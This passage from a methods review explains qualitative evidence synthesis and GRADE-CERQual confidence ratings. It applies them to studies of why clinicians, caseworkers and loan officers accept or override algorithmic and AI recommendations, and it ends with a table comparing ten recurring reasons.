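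When studies conflict, reviewers try to explain the difference, a step called refutational translation. For example, workers in Allegheny County described pressure to follow high scores, while teams in Douglas County hardly mentioned any, possibly because the counties had different rules about overrides. Reviewers may then combine their translations into a line of argument, a new account that appears in none of the studies. Here, the line of argument might be that a conversation with an official is worth little to a family if the official is afraid to depart from the score.

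A theme in a synthesis can be a reviewer's interpretation of a researcher's interpretation of what a nurse said. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that some qualitative researchers distrust synthesis because they think it damages the integrity of the original studies. The objection is strongest for reflexive thematic analysis, whose themes depend on the researcher who made them. Lewin and colleagues reply that people do not entirely construct social reality, so several studies of the same thing can give a deeper understanding than one.

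### Rating confidence in a finding

GRADE-CERQual is a system for rating how much confidence to place in each finding of a synthesis. Reviewers start at "high" and move down to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if they have serious enough concerns about any of four things:

- **Methodological limitations:** problems in how researchers designed or carried out the studies behind the finding.
- **Coherence:** how well the finding fits the data, including cases that contradict it.
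- **Adequacy:** how rich and how plentiful the data are.
- **Relevance:** how closely the people and settings in the studies match the review's question.

High confidence means that a finding very likely represents the subject of the review reasonably well. If reviewers have high confidence in the finding that clinicians worry about lawsuits, then some clinicians very probably do. High confidence does not mean that most clinicians share the worry or that the worry changes what they prescribe.

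### Why themes are not votes

The number of studies that mention a reason is a weak basis for ranking it against other reasons. Thomas and Harden note that a synthesis of concepts changes when a study adds a new concept or contradicts the others, but not when ten studies instead of five contain the same concept. *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions*, which presented the four-part version of CERQual in 2015, warns reviewers against simply counting studies, because a few rich studies may be more powerful than many thin ones.

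The number of studies behind a finding still matters, depending on the claim. Glenton, Carlsen and colleagues (2018), in a later paper in the CERQual series, had at most very minor concerns about the data behind a finding that parents thought they received too little information about vaccines. Seventeen studies supported it, and their data were often superficial, but the claim was simple. They had serious concerns about a finding that some hospitals detain mothers or babies until the bill is paid, because only two studies reported this, with little detail, and the claim was unexpected.

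Reviewers who use qualitative metasummary do count findings, and they treat a finding as more valid the more often it appears (Barnett-Page and Thomas, 2009, *Methods for the synthesis of qualitative research*). *Information sharing between family and friend carers of older adults*, a plan for a review that will use the method, gives the example of an issue that appears in 4 of 20 studies and so has a "frequency effect size" of 20%. The plan notes that this figure does not indicate statistical significance.

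A reason's frequency effect size, the percentage of studies that report it, can depend on what interviewers asked. Suppose a reviewer finds ten interview studies of loan officers. In three, the interviewers asked about blame, and officers in all three said they feared it. In the other seven, nobody asked, but officers in one study mentioned it anyway. The frequency effect size is 40%, even though officers reported the fear in every study where interviewers asked about it. The percentage of officers who fear blame could be higher or lower than 40%, because a study counts once whether one officer mentioned blame or all of them did.

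Counting how many studies report a reason can also count some people twice. Kawakami and colleagues' two papers on Allegheny County drew on many of the same workers, so a complaint that appears in both may come from one person.

### What clinicians say about AI

Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, used thematic synthesis to combine 13 studies from six countries, with a total of 238 doctors, nurses and other clinicians. They searched for studies published up to February 2024. They grouped eight descriptive themes, including "desired features" and "bias", under three analytical themes: the relationship between humans and machines, the effects of technology on the clinic, and the impact of AI on society. They cite Braun and Clarke's method for the descriptive themes, but Braun and Clarke would probably call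 "desired features" a topic summary rather than a theme.

The 21 findings that they rated are more informative than the themes. They had high confidence in 15, moderate confidence in five and low confidence in one. These ten bear most closely on whether clinicians would accept or override a system's advice:

| Finding | Studies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI could relieve clinicians of some tasks | 8 | High |
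| AI could support diagnosis and improve accuracy | 8 | High |
| Clinicians want to control AI and understand how it works | 6 | High |
| Clinicians are concerned about legal liability | 6 | High |
| Clinicians fear relying on AI too much | 5 | High |
| Clinicians disagree about whether to trust AI | 3 | High |
| AI could save time | 10 | Moderate |
| AI could take up time or disrupt work | 5 | Moderate |
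| Some clinicians fear that AI will replace them or reduce their role | 3 | Moderate |
| AI could harm relationships with patients because it lacks human connection | 2 | Low |

The finding with the most studies in this table has only a moderate rating. Bogdanffy and colleagues lowered the rating mainly because of concerns about coherence, and clinicians did contradict one another about whether AI would save time. The finding about trust is that opinions differ, so contradictory answers support it.

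The ratings also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Bogdanffy and colleagues list the same concerns about the findings on control and on being replaced (moderate for adequacy, minor for methods and coherence), but they lowered the rating only for the finding on being replaced. The finding on control also combines two claims with different support, because some clinicians wanted to know more about how AI works and others saw no need.

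How reviewers word a finding can affect its rating even more. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, another review of qualitative studies in primary care, reports high confidence in its finding that AI lacks human qualities such as empathy and that this raises concerns about the relationship with patients. It cites 12 studies for this finding, while Bogdanffy and colleagues cite two for a similar one. But the finding also covers physicians' fears of becoming data collectors, losing their jobs and having patients value their advice less, so a study could support one part without mentioning the others.

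Many of the clinicians in Bogdanffy and colleagues' review discussed AI in general or systems they might use one day. Three of the studies date from 2003 to 2013 and concern decision aids without machine learning. The review is therefore better evidence of clinicians' hopes and worries than of why they override a particular recommendation.

### Five headings for algorithm aversion

Burton and colleagues' *A systematic review of algorithm aversion in augmented decision making* (2020) covers more kinds of work. According to the summary in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the review groups the causes of and remedies for algorithm aversion under five headings: expectations and expertise, decision autonomy, incentivization, cognitive compatibility and divergent rationalities. The last two concern whether an algorithm fits the way people think and whether its standard for a good decision matches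 theirs.

These headings classify causes that researchers have proposed, whether or not people report them as reasons. Incentives have their own heading, for example, but the kitchen players hardly ever wrote about pay. No heading covers fairness or dignity, perhaps because research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied people who receive advice from a system rather than people judged by one. CERQual ratings would not suit this literature well, because much of it is experimental and CERQual is not meant for quantitative data.

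### Ten reasons compared

The table below is an original comparison of the studies described in earlier sections. A reason counts as recurrent if it appears in at least two settings and two kinds of evidence. The studies do not come from a systematic search, so "none found" means only that none of them clearly reported the reason. Some entries under "accept" describe the opposite of the reason named, such as a case where no context is missing.

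| Reason | To accept | To override | To reallocate | Kinds of evidence (settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The recorded facts settle the matter, as with a parking photograph | The worker knows a fact that the system lacks | An employee should assess clients with irregular incomes | Survey answers, interviews, recorded meetings, override comments (lending, child welfare, health care) |
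| Confirmation | The output matches the person's own view | The output is too far from that view to seem credible | None found | Interviews, think-aloud sessions, recorded meetings (health care, child welfare) |
| Confidence in one's own expertise | The person is unsure and lets the system decide | The person was sure before considering the advice | An AI should handle what the person doesn't understand, such as energy tariffs | Interviews, think-aloud sessions (health care, child welfare, household energy) |
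| Perceived accuracy or consistency | The system can use more data and doesn't have bad days | The advice led to bad results, or a score changed for no clear reason | An AI should handle large numbers of simple applications | Survey and experiment answers, interviews (lending, child welfare, an online game) |
| Intelligibility | The person can see why the advice makes sense | The person sees no logic in the advice, or sees a step to dispute | Allocators who can inspect the reasoning find something to correct | Experiment answers, think-aloud sessions, interviews (puzzles, health care) |
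| Fairness | The same rules apply to everyone | The system seems to treat one group worse | A human or an AI should decide because the other is prejudiced | Survey answers, interviews (lending, hiring, child welfare) |
| Accountability | The output helps to justify the decision | The person must answer for the result, so keeps the final say | A human should decide because a human can answer for mistakes | Survey answers, interviews (health care, the German survey's cases) |
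| Organisational pressure and workload | Overriding takes time or attracts scrutiny | Colleagues complain about pointless work, or an alert interrupts | Staff change a system's inputs to get foster parents more money | Interviews, observation, override comments (child welfare, health care) |
| Goal mismatch | The system serves a purpose the person supports | The system predicts something other than what the person wants to know | People are wary of an agent from a company with its own interests | Interviews, survey answers (child welfare, unemployment services, household energy) |
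| Dignity | None found | None found | A person, not a machine, should decide about a person | Interviews and workshops (lending, insurance, hiring) |

The first nine reasons meet the test, although goal mismatch barely does. Workers in Allegheny County explained it at length, but people elsewhere mostly mentioned it briefly.

Dignity is harder to classify. It came up in Binns and colleagues' interviews and in the workshops, but it is unclear whether it also came up in the German survey. The most common objection there was that every person is different. Respondents may have meant that they object to being treated as a number, which would make dignity a recurrent reason, or that the system would miss something important, which belongs under missing context. Many answers were too short to tell.

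### Reasons that work in both directions

Accountability can lead people to override a recommendation because they must answer for the result, or to accept it because it helps justify their decision. Both reasons came up in the interviews about the kidney tool. Many clinicians in Bogdanffy and colleagues' review feared legal action if they departed from an AI's recommendation. Others expected the law to shift responsibility from the clinician to the system, which would remove one reason for keeping control.

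Economic models also include reasons both to follow and to override recommendations. In the model described earlier, people follow a recommendation more often because they would face consequences for departing from it. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner 2024), workers make forecasts from their own information and an algorithm's signal, and how they use the signal reveals something about their ability. Less skilled workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. A loan officer might therefore accept more recommendations if her manager investigates every failed loan, and fewer if the manager is deciding which officers the software could replace, though she would be unlikely to give that second reason on an override form.

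A heavy workload makes people more likely to choose whichever response takes less effort. Agreeing was easier in Allegheny County, where overriding a very high score required a written explanation, while overriding was easier for the doctors in Riyadh. If staff complain about workload, an organisation would need to know which response its software makes easier before it could tell whether they were accepting or overriding too much.

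An explanation can also persuade one clinician and put off another, as it did in the 2023 sepsis study. In Bogdanffy and colleagues' review, some clinicians felt strongly that an AI should show how it reached its conclusion, while others were satisfied if it was accurate.

A count of how many people mentioned accountability or workload doesn't show whether that reason led them to accept or override the algorithm's decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what each person decided alongside each coded reason. This would also show whether the same reason leads to both outcomes within one group of staff or only across different workplaces.

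### Reasons confined to one setting or method

People reported worrying about pay only in written answers from online games that offered bonuses. Prescribers often promise on forms to monitor a patient, largely because the forms list that as an option. In Wisconsin, staff raised children's scores because the state tied payments to those scores. Staff in a county that only displays a score have no such motive.

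A reason's absence can also be informative. The 2015 CERQual paper gives the example of European parents who don't mention dysentery when asked about their children's health, probably because it is rare there. Similarly, a researcher can't learn whether fear of blame matters in a hospital by studying people who sort images and have no manager.

Reasons that don't recur can still matter a great deal. If payments lead an agency's staff to raise scores, the raised scores distort its records even if this happens nowhere else. A bank that looked only at recurring reasons could miss a problem caused by its own bonus scheme.

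### Shared reasons or shared questions

Researchers may find the same reasons because they ask about the same things. For example, Nouis asked about responsibility, as did Samhammer and colleagues. Questions about fairness appeared in both the German survey and the study by Binns and colleagues.

The studies aren't fully independent either. Sivaraman worked on both sepsis studies and both of Kawakami and colleagues' papers on Allegheny County, so some of the agreement between health care and child welfare comes from studies with overlapping research teams. France and colleagues ask reviewers to describe how their own backgrounds may have influenced a synthesis. The same applies to a comparison table, because its labels can make reasons look more alike than they were. For example, "missing context" in the table covers a father in jail, a young adult's short credit history and a patient who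 can't tolerate a drug.

Selective publication of studies or findings may add to the problem. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* describes this dissemination bias as a possible fifth part of CERQual that is still under development. A study in which staff accepted a system's output and said little about it might be harder to publish than one full of vivid complaints, which could make reasons for overriding seem more common than they are.

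Missing context is the reason least likely to have come up only because researchers asked about it. Caseworkers in Douglas County raised it unprompted, doctors wrote it on override forms that didn't list it as an option, and Allegheny County workers' decisions about the faulty scores largely support it. Confirmation also has some unprompted support, from the same Douglas County meetings.

However, Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies here too. People may give the same reason because they share a belief, in this case that a computer can't know everything relevant to a case. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites research showing that consumers resist medical AI when they think it ignores what is unique about each patient. They can believe this without knowing what the AI takes into account. Even a reason that recurs in every study may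 therefore be a popular explanation and only sometimes the cause of a decision.

Reviewers could separate some of these possibilities by recording whether the interviewer was the first to raise each theme in each study. For accountability, this would distinguish the two hospital studies that asked about responsibility from the German survey, where respondents raised it when asked only about fairness.
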